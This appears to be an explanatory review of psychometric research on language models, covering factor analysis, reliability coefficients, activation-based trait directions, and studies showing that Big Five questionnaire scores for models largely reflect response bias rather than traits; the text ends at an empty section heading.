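# Personality dimensions specific to language models: evidence from behavior and activations

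## What a trait axis is and how one is found

Large language models differ in habits as well as in ability. Some decline borderline requests that others answer, and some add caveats and offers of further help to a short fact that others simply state. Psychologists describe similar differences between people in terms of traits, which are dispositions that appear across many situations and vary between individuals. The standard scheme for humans is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait axis is a dimension that orders models, or states of one model, by how strongly they show a trait.

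Most early work gave human questionnaires to models. Several researchers now argue that models need their own dimensions, such as a propensity to refuse or a habit of deferring to the user. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue from the definition of a trait. Psychologists expect a trait to be internal, to be stable over time, to be consistent across situations, to differ between individuals, to influence behavior and to summarize that behavior well. From published Big Five results, Zierahn and colleagues judge that models fully meet none of these six conditions. Some questionnaire items, such as "I am the life of the party", also have no obvious meaning for a chatbot. The team leaves open the possibility that models have stable characteristics of another kind, and suggests strictness in following instructions and stylistic tendencies as candidates.

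In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2027) uses measurement theory to reach a similar conclusion. What a score means depends on who is answering, so even if a scale works for people, researchers must validate its interpretation again for models. Lin recommends "computational analogs" of psychological concepts, which keep a concept's role in theory but allow a different underlying mechanism.

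### Three senses of "model-native"

An axis can be model-native in three senses, the weakest being that the questions used to find it are about model behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or elaborating unasked. Contreras uses "LLM-native" only to mean that the items cover such behavior, and does not claim that they predict behavior better than items from human questionnaires.

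A stronger claim is that the structure comes from model data, meaning that behaviors are grouped by how they vary together across models. Contreras also grouped items this way. The items were first written under 12 headings, then regrouped into five dimensions based on the answers of 25 models. The largest dimension drew items from 11 of the 12 headings. By contrast, a refusal score made by adding up the answers to twenty items about refusal has native content but no native structure, because the person who wrote the items chose the grouping.

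The most ambitious approach defines the axis using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations while models played 275 roles, then looked for the main ways in which the recordings differed. An internal axis can still describe a human trait. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built internal axes for 20 behavioral patterns taken from human scales, including organization, modesty and sensation seeking. An axis can therefore be native to the model in how it is computed but borrowed from human psychology in what it describes, so it helps to check which sense of "native" a study uses.

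### Where the Big Five came from

The Big Five model of human personality is based on the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that the differences between people that matter to a community end up as words in its language. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an English dictionary and classed about 4,500 of them as names of traits. Later psychologists shortened the list, had people rate themselves or others on the remaining words, and applied factor analysis, a method that explains correlations among many measures by a few unobserved variables. Five groups of words appeared repeatedly, and Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five.

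The five dimensions are therefore a finding about the particular people who gave and received the ratings. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory* that the model rests on word studies in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, whose languages are closely related. An analysis of the 272 most common words for describing people in Khoekhoegowab, a click language of Namibia, instead gave 11 factors, including gossip and temperance. Scales built on those words also explained more of the variation in nearly all the health, religious and income measures than an imported six-trait questionnaire did.

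Personality questionnaires have a mixed record when used outside the populations they were developed for. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, gave a translated 44-item inventory to 632 Tsimane forager-farmers in Bolivia and found two main factors instead of the expected five. The five-factor model fitted Tsimane who had attended school no better, so schooling did not explain the result. Bailey, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, found no support for five factors in the self-reports of 110 people in Paraguay.

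Other evidence supports the five-factor scheme. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls the five factors nearly universal because they apply in most of the languages and cultures that researchers have examined. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a 19-country survey in which a short Big Five questionnaire kept its structure in every country, although it was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement.

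That dispute does not need settling for language models. If the five factors might differ between human societies, nobody can assume they hold for a model trained on text and then trained as an assistant. Contreras cites several attempts that failed to recover the five factors from models' answers.

### Factor analysis with four measures

Suppose someone scores a large number of models on four habits: refusing, warning, elaborating beyond the question, and adding preambles. Put each score on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1. A one-factor model then says

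$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

where $x_i$ is a model's score on habit $i$, $F$ is the unobserved factor, $\lambda_i$ is the loading (how strongly the measure depends on the factor), and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that measure. If the $e_i$ are unrelated to $F$ and to one another, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. With a loading of .9 for refusing and .8 for warning, the two should correlate at .9 × .8 = .72. Loadings of .7 for elaborating and .6 for preambles fill in the rest:

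| | Refusing | Warning | Elaborating | Preambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 1 | .72 | .63 | .54 |
| Warning | .72 | 1 | .56 | .48 |
| Elaborating | .63 | .56 | 1 | .42 |
| Preambles | .54 | .48 | .42 | 1 |

The analyst sees only this table and has to work backwards to the loadings. Two measures would not be enough, because .72 could be .9 × .8 or .96 × .75. A third measure settles it, since the squared loading of refusing must be .72 × .63 / .56 = .81, which gives a loading of .9. Four measures give six correlations but only four loadings to adjust, so a one-factor model may not fit. If refusing correlated with warning at .72 and elaborating with preambles at .42, while the other four correlations were near .05, no set of loadings on one factor would reproduce the table. The analyst would need two factors, say caution and wordiness.

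In Contreras's questionnaire data, unneeded warnings group with wordiness in how models describe themselves. The item about adding safety warnings or disclaimers that a response may not need loaded .44 on a factor called Verbosity, along with items about preambles (.57) and unrequested background (.69). Items about declining when in doubt loaded on a separate factor, Guardedness.

The example uses exploratory factor analysis, in which every measure may load on every factor and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. The analyst also picks a rotation, which is one of the sets of axes that fit the correlations equally well. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* notes that intuition and experience still play a large part in fixing the number of factors. In Contreras's data, a standard automatic rule that keeps only factors stronger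 than those found in random numbers gave 19 factors. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five.

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which measures load on which factor, sets the remaining loadings to zero, and tests how well that model reproduces the correlations. In this harder test, Contreras's five factors scored .528 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and the study plan required more than .90. Contreras attributes the low score to the strictness of such models when the factors are broad and the items many, and relies on replication instead. Still, the score means that a simple five-factor model leaves much of the correlation among items unexplained.

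Principal component analysis differs from factor analysis, though the two are often confused. A component is a weighted sum of the measures, with weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. It has no separate term for the variance unique to each measure, so some of that variance ends up in the component. For the table above, the first component correlates .89, .85, .80 and .73 with the four habits and accounts for 67% of the total variance, whereas the common factor accounts for 57.5%. Multiplying .80 by .73 gives an implied correlation of .58 between elaborating and preambles, but their actual correlation is .42. Components are useful for compressing data, but testing whether a shared cause could explain the correlations requires the factor model.

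### Two coefficients: congruence and alpha

Tucker's congruence coefficient tells whether two analyses have found the same factor. If a factor has loadings $x_i$ in one data set and $y_i$ in another, then

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Researchers conventionally treat a coefficient of .95 or more as equivalence. This threshold is lenient when all the loadings are positive and similar in size. For example, comparing the loadings .9, .8, .7, .6 with the same numbers in reverse order gives a coefficient of .957, even though preambles then load highest and refusing lowest. The threshold is harder to reach when the list also includes measures that should load near zero.

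Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items of one scale rise and fall together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their sum. In the toy table, the four variances add up to 4 and the variance of the sum is 10.7, so alpha is .83. If the items were unrelated, these two numbers would be equal and alpha would be zero. Alpha is negative when items tend to move in opposite directions.

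A high alpha does not prove that there is one factor. Twenty items in two unrelated clusters of ten, correlating .63 within each cluster, still give an alpha of .89. With models, as Lin describes, training that pushes a model toward agreeable, socially desirable answers can also make items correlate regardless of their content, which raises alpha.

### Directions inside a model

A language model processes text in small units called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for the token, often thousands of them, called an activation. One can treat the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in this space is another list with the same number of entries, usually scaled to length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The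 result measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In two dimensions, for example, projecting the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

Researchers commonly get a trait vector by taking a model's average activations on text that shows the trait and subtracting its average activations on text that doesn't. They then test whether the vector affects behavior by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. This test is needed because any two collections of text will differ somewhat in their average activations, so a difference vector alone shows very little.

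Lu and colleagues used a method closer to the statistics above. For each role, they averaged a model's activations over its answers to get one vector. They then subtracted the overall mean from these vectors and ran a principal component analysis. Each component is a direction inside that model, and it has no direct counterpart in another model because the two models' activations don't share coordinates. To compare models, they checked whether the same roles fell at the same ends of each component.

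### Who counts as the individual

All these methods need a set of individuals that differ. In a human questionnaire, the individuals are people. In a study of language models, they can be different models, repeated runs of one model, personas that a model is prompted to adopt, or copies of one model after different further training (fine-tuning). This choice can change which behaviors appear to go together. For example, models that refuse more might also warn more, because a cautious developer trains for both. But if one model answers the same borderline request many times, each answer might contain a refusal or a warning but not both, because an answer that refuses doesn't need a warning.

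Psychologists have debated what group data can show about an individual. *If Gordon Allport was right* defends Allport's view that factors found across people describe an abstract average person rather than any particular one. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* disputes the claim that group data rule out any test of structure within a person.

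A formula from *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how models rate words, makes the difference concrete. It splits the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on repetition $k$ into

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_i$ what all models agree on about the word, $\beta_j$ a model's general lean toward high or low ratings, $\iota_{ij}$ that model's own view of that word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ noise from one repetition to the next. Read "questionnaire item" for "word" and the same split applies to self-reports.

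When the individuals are different models, the agreement term is the same for all of them and drops out, leaving the lean and the model-specific views. A lean raises or lowers all of a model's answers at once, so it can produce a factor by itself. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with a large human sample and found that differences between models mostly reflect a directional response bias, whereas those between people mostly reflect traits.

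The small number of models is also a problem. With 25 models, two unrelated measures will correlate beyond ±.40 about one time in twenty, so many of the 28,680 pairs formed by Contreras's 240 items could correlate that strongly by chance. The 25 models also aren't independent, because they come from only 17 developers. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the Verbosity factor with its original version fell to .611.

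Repeated runs of one model differ only by noise. Contreras reports alphas between .930 and .974 across models, but across the 30 runs of a single model, the alpha for Guardedness ranges from −.73 to .33. Contreras put every item in a fresh conversation, so nothing connected run 7 of one item to run 7 of another that could make the answers vary together. The low alphas are therefore not evidence against the trait. Asking all the items in one conversation might produce correlations across runs, though these would probably reflect a temporary state of the conversation.

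A researcher can create hundreds of individuals from one model by prompting it with different personas. The variation between them then comes from the prompts, and it can be small compared with variation from other sources. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), where personas chose among responses to described situations, the persona explained about 3.7% of the variance (a lower bound, according to the study) and the situation about 39%. The underlying model can also matter more than the persona. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how many comments per post simulated users wrote. In runs that mixed four models, the persona alone accounted for 5.6% of the variance and the model alone for 31.7%.

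Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of one model from before its assistant training, feeding it the trained model's answers, and got nearly identical components. They infer that the persona axes probably come from the original training text. If so, the axes describe how characters differ in writing, and a model's habits when nobody assigns it a role could vary along different axes.

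Comparing fine-tuned copies of one model comes closest to an experiment because the researcher knows what changed, but further training has effects of its own. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined spillover, the change in one trait when training targets another. Among copies trained to imitate example answers, the drift caused by training that targeted no particular trait correlated at .58 with the spillover. The first factor in a factor analysis of such copies could therefore reflect how much further training each one had, and an analyst might mistake it for a psychological trait. Mixing copies with separate models can also count one lineage several times. Liu and colleagues, for example, profiled Llama-3.1-8B and two fine-tuned copies of it, one trained on good medical data and one on bad, alongside models from other families.

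## Human personality questionnaires given to language models

A model's answers to a human questionnaire hardly vary. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Most items got the same answer every time, but factor analysis needs answers that vary. Researchers have since created variation by prompting one model to play many people, by running it hundreds of times, or by testing many different models. It is also still common to simply report the scores. For example, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.5 and other current models on the 16PF, an older questionnaire with sixteen personality scales, and on scales for depression, attachment style and temperament.

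### One model playing many people

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same 100 personas. Each persona was a few short statements about a fictional person, such as a vegan who does yoga every day and works in marketing. The models answered all 60 items of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, in character, and the team extracted five principal components from the answers.

Human answers to the BFI-2 separate cleanly into five components, one for each personality dimension, with reverse-worded items (those where agreement means a low score) loading in the opposite direction. This is a demanding standard because the questionnaire's developers chose items partly to produce this pattern. None of the three models' answers separated into these components, whether the model was given each item in a fresh conversation or with all its earlier answers in view. Only GPT-4 showed some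 tendency to treat reverse-worded items as opposites.

The team also ran confirmatory factor analyses. The table gives the comparative fit index of a five-factor model and the average Cronbach's alpha of the five scales, for the runs with a fresh conversation per item:

| | Average alpha | Fit of five-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .85 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .53 |
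| Humans | .87 | .71 |

The human fit figure comes from a different questionnaire, the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers. People's answers also fall short of the usual standard of .95, so a low index alone is weak evidence against models, and the comparison with people matters more. GPT-4 comes closest to people, averaging .74 against their .79 when Sühr and colleagues fitted each dimension separately. When they split each dimension into its three subscales (extraversion, for example, into sociability, assertiveness and energy level), the human figure rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .50, so GPT-4's answers follow the broad dimensions better than their finer divisions.

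The values of Cronbach's alpha look much better than the fit indices, and GPT-4's alpha is higher than the human one. Sühr and colleagues warn that alpha can't be used to measure reliability here because it assumes a factor model that the answers don't fit.

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as 150 characters, each described in four or five sentences, and as 1,000 real participants in a British survey, each described mostly by demographic facts such as age, occupation and income.

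With the short descriptions, GPT-4's loadings were comparable to human ones on four dimensions, but on neuroticism all but one were below .40. With the demographic profiles, the five-factor model failed for GPT-4 because the covariance matrix had a negative eigenvalue, meaning that some combination of the variables would need a negative variance. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the dimensions were too highly correlated. With the short descriptions, the five traits correlated much more strongly with one another in both models' answers than they do in people. With the demographic profiles, the correlations were still higher than in people, but the results were less clear.

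The demographic condition is a hard test because it gives a language model almost no basis for answering consistently. Age and income barely predict how outgoing someone is, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. Fit indices can also mislead in this condition. GPT-3.5 matched the human data on two of the three indices even though most of its loadings were below .50. When items barely correlate, a factor model has few correlations to get wrong and so appears to fit well. The third index, which is less prone to this problem, was .57 for GPT-3.5 and .75 for people.

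Both studies estimated dozens of loadings from 100 or 150 personas, a small sample for that many. Sampling error could blur some of the blocks, but it doesn't easily explain why the traits correlated too strongly.

### One model answering hundreds of times

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models without using personas, varying the temperature between 0 and 1. They compared these with responses from 365 people in the UK. They used two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality dimensions, including one for honesty and humility. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale covers psychopathy, sadistic cruelty and two forms of entitlement.

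GPT-4 Turbo was excluded from the analysis because it answered a number of items identically in all 401 runs. On the dark-traits scale, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared too little variance to justify factor analysis, so only the HEXACO-60 remained. Its six-dimension model fitted the human answers only moderately (comparative fit index .75). For GPT-3.5 Turbo it gave an improper solution, with correlations between factors above 1, and for GPT-4 the estimation did not converge.

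Peereboom and colleagues then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which does not specify in advance which items belong together. The factors from human responses were mostly interpretable, but in both GPT models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever their subject. A few of GPT-4's smaller factors grouped related items on honesty or emotionality. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures did not make the factors easier to interpret.

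The same data show how average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above the human sample on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, but this may not mean the model is dangerous, because its traits were not related in the way they are in people. Runs that scored higher on any of the four dark traits, including sadism, also tended to score higher on honesty-humility (correlations of .40 or .41), whereas people who score higher on the dark traits tend to score lower on it (−.33 to −.57).

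These results are evidence against using the scores, but much weaker evidence about whether the models have traits, because repeated runs of one model differ only by noise. If one person filled in the HEXACO-60 four hundred times, nobody would expect the six dimensions to appear in the differences between attempts. Peereboom and colleagues explicitly treat a model as a population from which each run draws a member, and they accept that the structure can't be estimated if a model is one individual.

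Similar failures occur outside general personality tests. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker gave six models a questionnaire about styles of humor, and none reproduced its four constructs.

### Many models, each as one individual

The closest parallel to a human study is to test many models and treat each as a person. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, did this with 244 models from 49 families. They first rated five Big Five inventories for content validity, meaning how well the items suit what they are supposed to measure. Items in their original human wording did not have sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could. They then gave the best inventory to all 244 models.

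Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more, so the five-factor structure did not appear. A model's score on one of these four dimensions accounts for at least 85% of the variance in another, so separate labels add very little. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned variants (versions trained further to follow instructions) suggested that this training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality and mislead people who use them to compare or govern models.

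How damaging the 3% is depends on what makes up the other 97%. If it were random variation between runs, repetition would remove most of it. Averaging 100 independent runs would raise the models' share to about 76%. If it came from patterns common to all models, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism, it would not affect how the models rank. But if each model's score depended on the exact wording of the prompt, a ranking from one wording might not hold for another. The 3% shows that models resemble each other, but it doesn't by itself rule out a dependable ranking. The merged dimensions are stronger evidence against the Big Five, since averaging would not separate them.

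### The case for valid scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the opposing case in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, and on the 44-item inventory that Petrov and colleagues used. They varied the prompts by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale, for 1,250 profiles per model. A model passed only if its scales were internally consistent, its scores for the same trait agreed across the two questionnaires, and its scores for different traits stayed distinct. Its scores also had to relate to other measures as they do in people, with higher agreeableness going with less aggression, for instance.

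For the large instruction-tuned models Flan-PaLM 540B (from Google) and GPT-4o, matching scales on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average, compared with −.01 to .05 for the base models. The base model PaLM 62B had alphas from −.55 to .67, while the alphas for tuned versions of the same size were mostly above .90.

The requirement that different traits stay distinct was harder to meet. Serapio-García and colleagues required the correlation between matching scales to exceed the average correlation between non-matching ones by at least .40, ignoring signs. For GPT-4o, the difference was .48. Since its matching scales correlated at .90, scales meant to measure different traits still correlated at about .42 on average. The same calculation gives .56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is consistent with the inflated correlations that Petrov and colleagues found, so the two studies' data differ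 less than their conclusions suggest.

Serapio-García and colleagues judged conventional factor analysis unsuitable for their data for three reasons. They were not constructing a new test. Their 1,250 profiles reused the same 50 self-descriptions, so the profiles did not vary at random as separate people would. They also scored each trait by averaging its items, so they considered reliability and correlations with other measures sufficient.

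The second reason is sound, but it also weakens their own argument. The .90 correlations come from the same 1,250 profiles, so if 50 recycled characters are too artificial a sample for factor analysis, they also limit what those correlations can show. The third reason is less convincing. Two questionnaires can agree closely because both reflect a general impression of a good or bad character, and examining the factors is one way to check for this.

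The team did run an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution", on the 13 models that passed the preliminary checks. They extracted five factors for each model and counted how many of the 300 items loaded at least .30 on the factor they belong to in human data. More than 72% of items did for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. This structure is much more human-like than what Sühr and colleagues found, although .30 is a lenient threshold, since an item with that loading shares only 9% of its variance with the factor.

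They also compared the factor scores with the ordinary scale scores. The average correlation was .73 for Flan-PaLM 540B and .71 for GPT-4o, which they took as support for the ordinary scores. But some scales matched poorly, with correlations of only .38 for neuroticism in Flan-PaLM 540B and .41 for extraversion in GPT-4o.

A large tuned model can play a character fairly consistently and change it on request, and its answers then have roughly the same structure as people's answers. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts with 104 trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of the 12 models they tried, scores closely followed the requested level (average rank correlations of .80 or more). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, claims only that a model's style of response can mimic human personality traits.

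Mimicry of this kind requires knowledge of which traits tend to go together in people, and models clearly have it. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) examined how models describe people with trait words and found a structure similar to the Big Five, with five factors explaining 74.3% of the variance. Models can have this knowledge without having the traits themselves, just as a novelist can write a convincing introvert without being one.

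Models may also already know the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorized the items, knew the scoring rules, and could choose answers to reach a target score. It reports contamination in most models, including with the 44-item inventory. High agreement between two famous questionnaires could therefore come partly from models recognizing which scale an item belongs to.

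Peereboom and colleagues happened to include a scale too new for the models to have memorized, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale. It appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. The models' answers to it had even less structure than their answers to the HEXACO-60. Familiarity with a questionnaire may help models give orderly answers, although the two scales' items also differ in other ways.

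### From missing factors to missing traits

Peereboom and colleagues suggest that these traits may not exist in language models at all. Sühr and colleagues think models probably lack *human* personality traits, but allow that they may have a different construct that one might still call personality. This more careful reading is better supported, because factors can fail to appear for several reasons unrelated to whether a trait exists.

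A factor analysis can miss a trait when individuals vary too little on it. Suppose two measures have loadings of .9 and .8 on the same factor and correlate at .72 in an ordinary population. If the factor's variance were a twentieth of its original size, and everything peculiar to each measure stayed the same, the correlation would fall to .12. The trait would still influence both answers as strongly as before, but a factor analysis of a modest sample would probably miss it. This could happen with language models if developers all train them toward the same helpful manner.

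Low variation can't explain everything, though, because it would make all the correlations weak, and Zierahn and colleagues found four dimensions correlating at .92 or more. Something must be making those dimensions vary together.

Social desirability is one possible explanation. If models differ mainly in how far training has pushed them toward socially approved answers, their scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness will rise together while neuroticism falls. The shift between base and tuned models fits this explanation. So do the data of Serapio-García and colleagues, in which tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on the first four traits and lower on neuroticism. The same training also seems to make answers coherent enough to score, since base models failed nearly every check. Researchers who want coherent answers therefore have to use tuned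 models, whose answers training has made more alike.

A single desirability axis might be a real difference between models, or it might be a way of answering questionnaires that is unrelated to their other behavior, like the response bias described in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

Another reason for caution is what these studies count as an individual. Persona studies test how well a model portrays differences between people. If the model has a strong tendency of its own, such as excessive caution, that tendency could raise or lower every persona's scores by the same amount, which would not change the correlations. Studies of repeated runs can miss it in the same way. Of the designs here, only the comparison of 244 models could detect such a tendency, and many of those models are closely related because they come from only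 49 families.

Factor analysis also can't find a dimension that none of the items measure. Big Five inventories have items about parties and tidiness, but none about refusing a request or inventing a reference. Contreras gave 25 models both the 44-item inventory and a set of items about model behavior. No correlation between the two sets of scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was .53, and 25 models are too few to rule out moderate relationships, but the result is compatible with models differing in ways that human inventories don't cover.

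### The conceptual objection

Some of the five dimensions may make no sense for a model, so better data would not resolve every objection. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn and colleagues, March 2026) reviews the published evidence on each of the six conditions for a trait.

The condition that a trait be internal is hardest to apply to neuroticism. Psychologists ground traits in a person's thoughts and feelings, and neuroticism is largely about feelings, such as anxiety. The HEXACO-60's emotionality scale has the same problem. One item that Peereboom and colleagues gave the GPT models reads "I feel like crying when I see other people crying". A low score means that a person is seldom distressed, but for a model it could mean that it seldom produces distressed text, that it has no distress to report, or that its developers trained it to sound steady. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between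 these explanations.

On the other conditions the evidence is mixed or thin:

- **Stability over time.** Some studies got similar scores on repeated testing and another found limited stability. Missing test-retest coefficients make a firm conclusion impossible.
- **Consistency across situations.** Scores change with the wording of the prompt and with assigned personalities, and models also adapt to the person they are talking to.
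- **Differences between individuals.** Most studies find the same socially desirable profile in model after model, with extraversion the least uniform dimension.
- **Influence on behavior.** Prompted personalities change the posts and essays a model writes and the risks it takes, but self-reported traits don't consistently predict honesty, sycophancy or social bias.
- **Usefulness as a summary.** Many items don't apply to models, which often refuse to answer them.

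These objections differ in strength. A model that changes its answers when told to play an introvert gives little evidence of inconsistency, since a person would do the same. Changes caused by trivial rewording are more serious, because nothing in the request calls for a different answer. More testing could easily fix the shortage of test-retest data. The objection that the items are unsuitable is somewhat weaker now that a later study by the same team has found sufficient content validity in adapted items.

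Evidence on neuroticism, the dimension that depends most on feeling, is mixed. The neuroticism factor did not hold together for GPT-4 in the work of Petrov and colleagues. But in the exploratory analysis of Serapio-García and colleagues, GPT-4o's neuroticism scores matched their factor at .79, better than its extraversion scores did. How well a factor holds together evidently depends on the model, the questionnaire and the personas, and it doesn't show whether a model feels anything.

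One solution is to define the trait by what a model does. "Neuroticism" would then mean a tendency to produce anxious or self-doubting text across many situations, which researchers could measure without asking the model how it feels. This tendency might satisfy all six conditions in some models, but the definition would leave out the emotional experience that the human scale is meant to capture.

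## Response bias as an explanation of the scores

A model can agree both that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool. If it does this consistently, a questionnaire with only items like "I worry about things" will give it a stable, high neuroticism score that has nothing to do with neuroticism. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff argue that most differences between models on human tests arise in this way.

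### Separating trait from bias

The argument depends on comparing reverse-worded (or reverse-keyed) items with ordinary, forward-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Reversing an item flips the effect of the trait but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so a respondent's mean answers to forward and reverse items are approximately

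$$\bar{F}_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad \bar{R}_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

On a five-point scale with midpoint 3, a model with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 has a forward mean of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and a reverse mean of 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding half the difference between the means to the midpoint recovers the trait level: 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4. Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum recovers the bias: (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = 0.5.

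A test with only forward items would give a score of 4.5 both to this model and to a model with an average trait level (3) and a bias of 1.5. Reverse items distinguish the two because the second model's mean on those is also 4.5.

The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. Since $2m$ is a constant, the covariance of the two means is

$$\text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = -\sigma_\theta^2 + \text{Cov}(\theta, b) - \text{Cov}(b, \theta) + \sigma_b^2 = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

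The covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are also independent, both means have variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ (ignoring noise), and the correlation $\rho$ between them gives the share of variance due to bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

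Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with archived answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The table gives the correlation between the means of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

| | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
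|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

Response bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them doesn't change the conclusion. Even at the lowest confidence bound for any trait, +.42 for agreeableness, bias would account for 71% of the variance.

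These shares depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait and on how biased they are. A bias no larger than an ordinary person's could still dominate if the models barely differed in the trait. This matters most for the ten proprietary models, whose typical bias was about the same as the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly, but ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

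Among the 46 open-weight models, which have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the amount of bias fell only slightly as model size increased. The correlations with the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none was significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −.29 to be significant, so the data don't rule out a modest decline.

Results from Contreras suggest that item content matters more in leading commercial and large open-weight models, which make up most of that 25-model panel. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, four of the five scales had alphas between .63 and .80. Response bias alone would not easily produce values that high, because 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed. The extraversion scale, however, showed the pattern that bias would produce, with an alpha of only .167 for the full scale and .932 for its forward items alone.

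Meyer and colleagues' findings also apply only to models answering as themselves. Serapio-García and colleagues had models answer the same 300 items in character. Because the questionnaire is nearly balanced, the high alphas of their tuned models mean that the answers followed the items' content. The two results are compatible because assigning different characters creates large trait differences that are absent when every model answers as an assistant.

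### Response orthogonality and reliability

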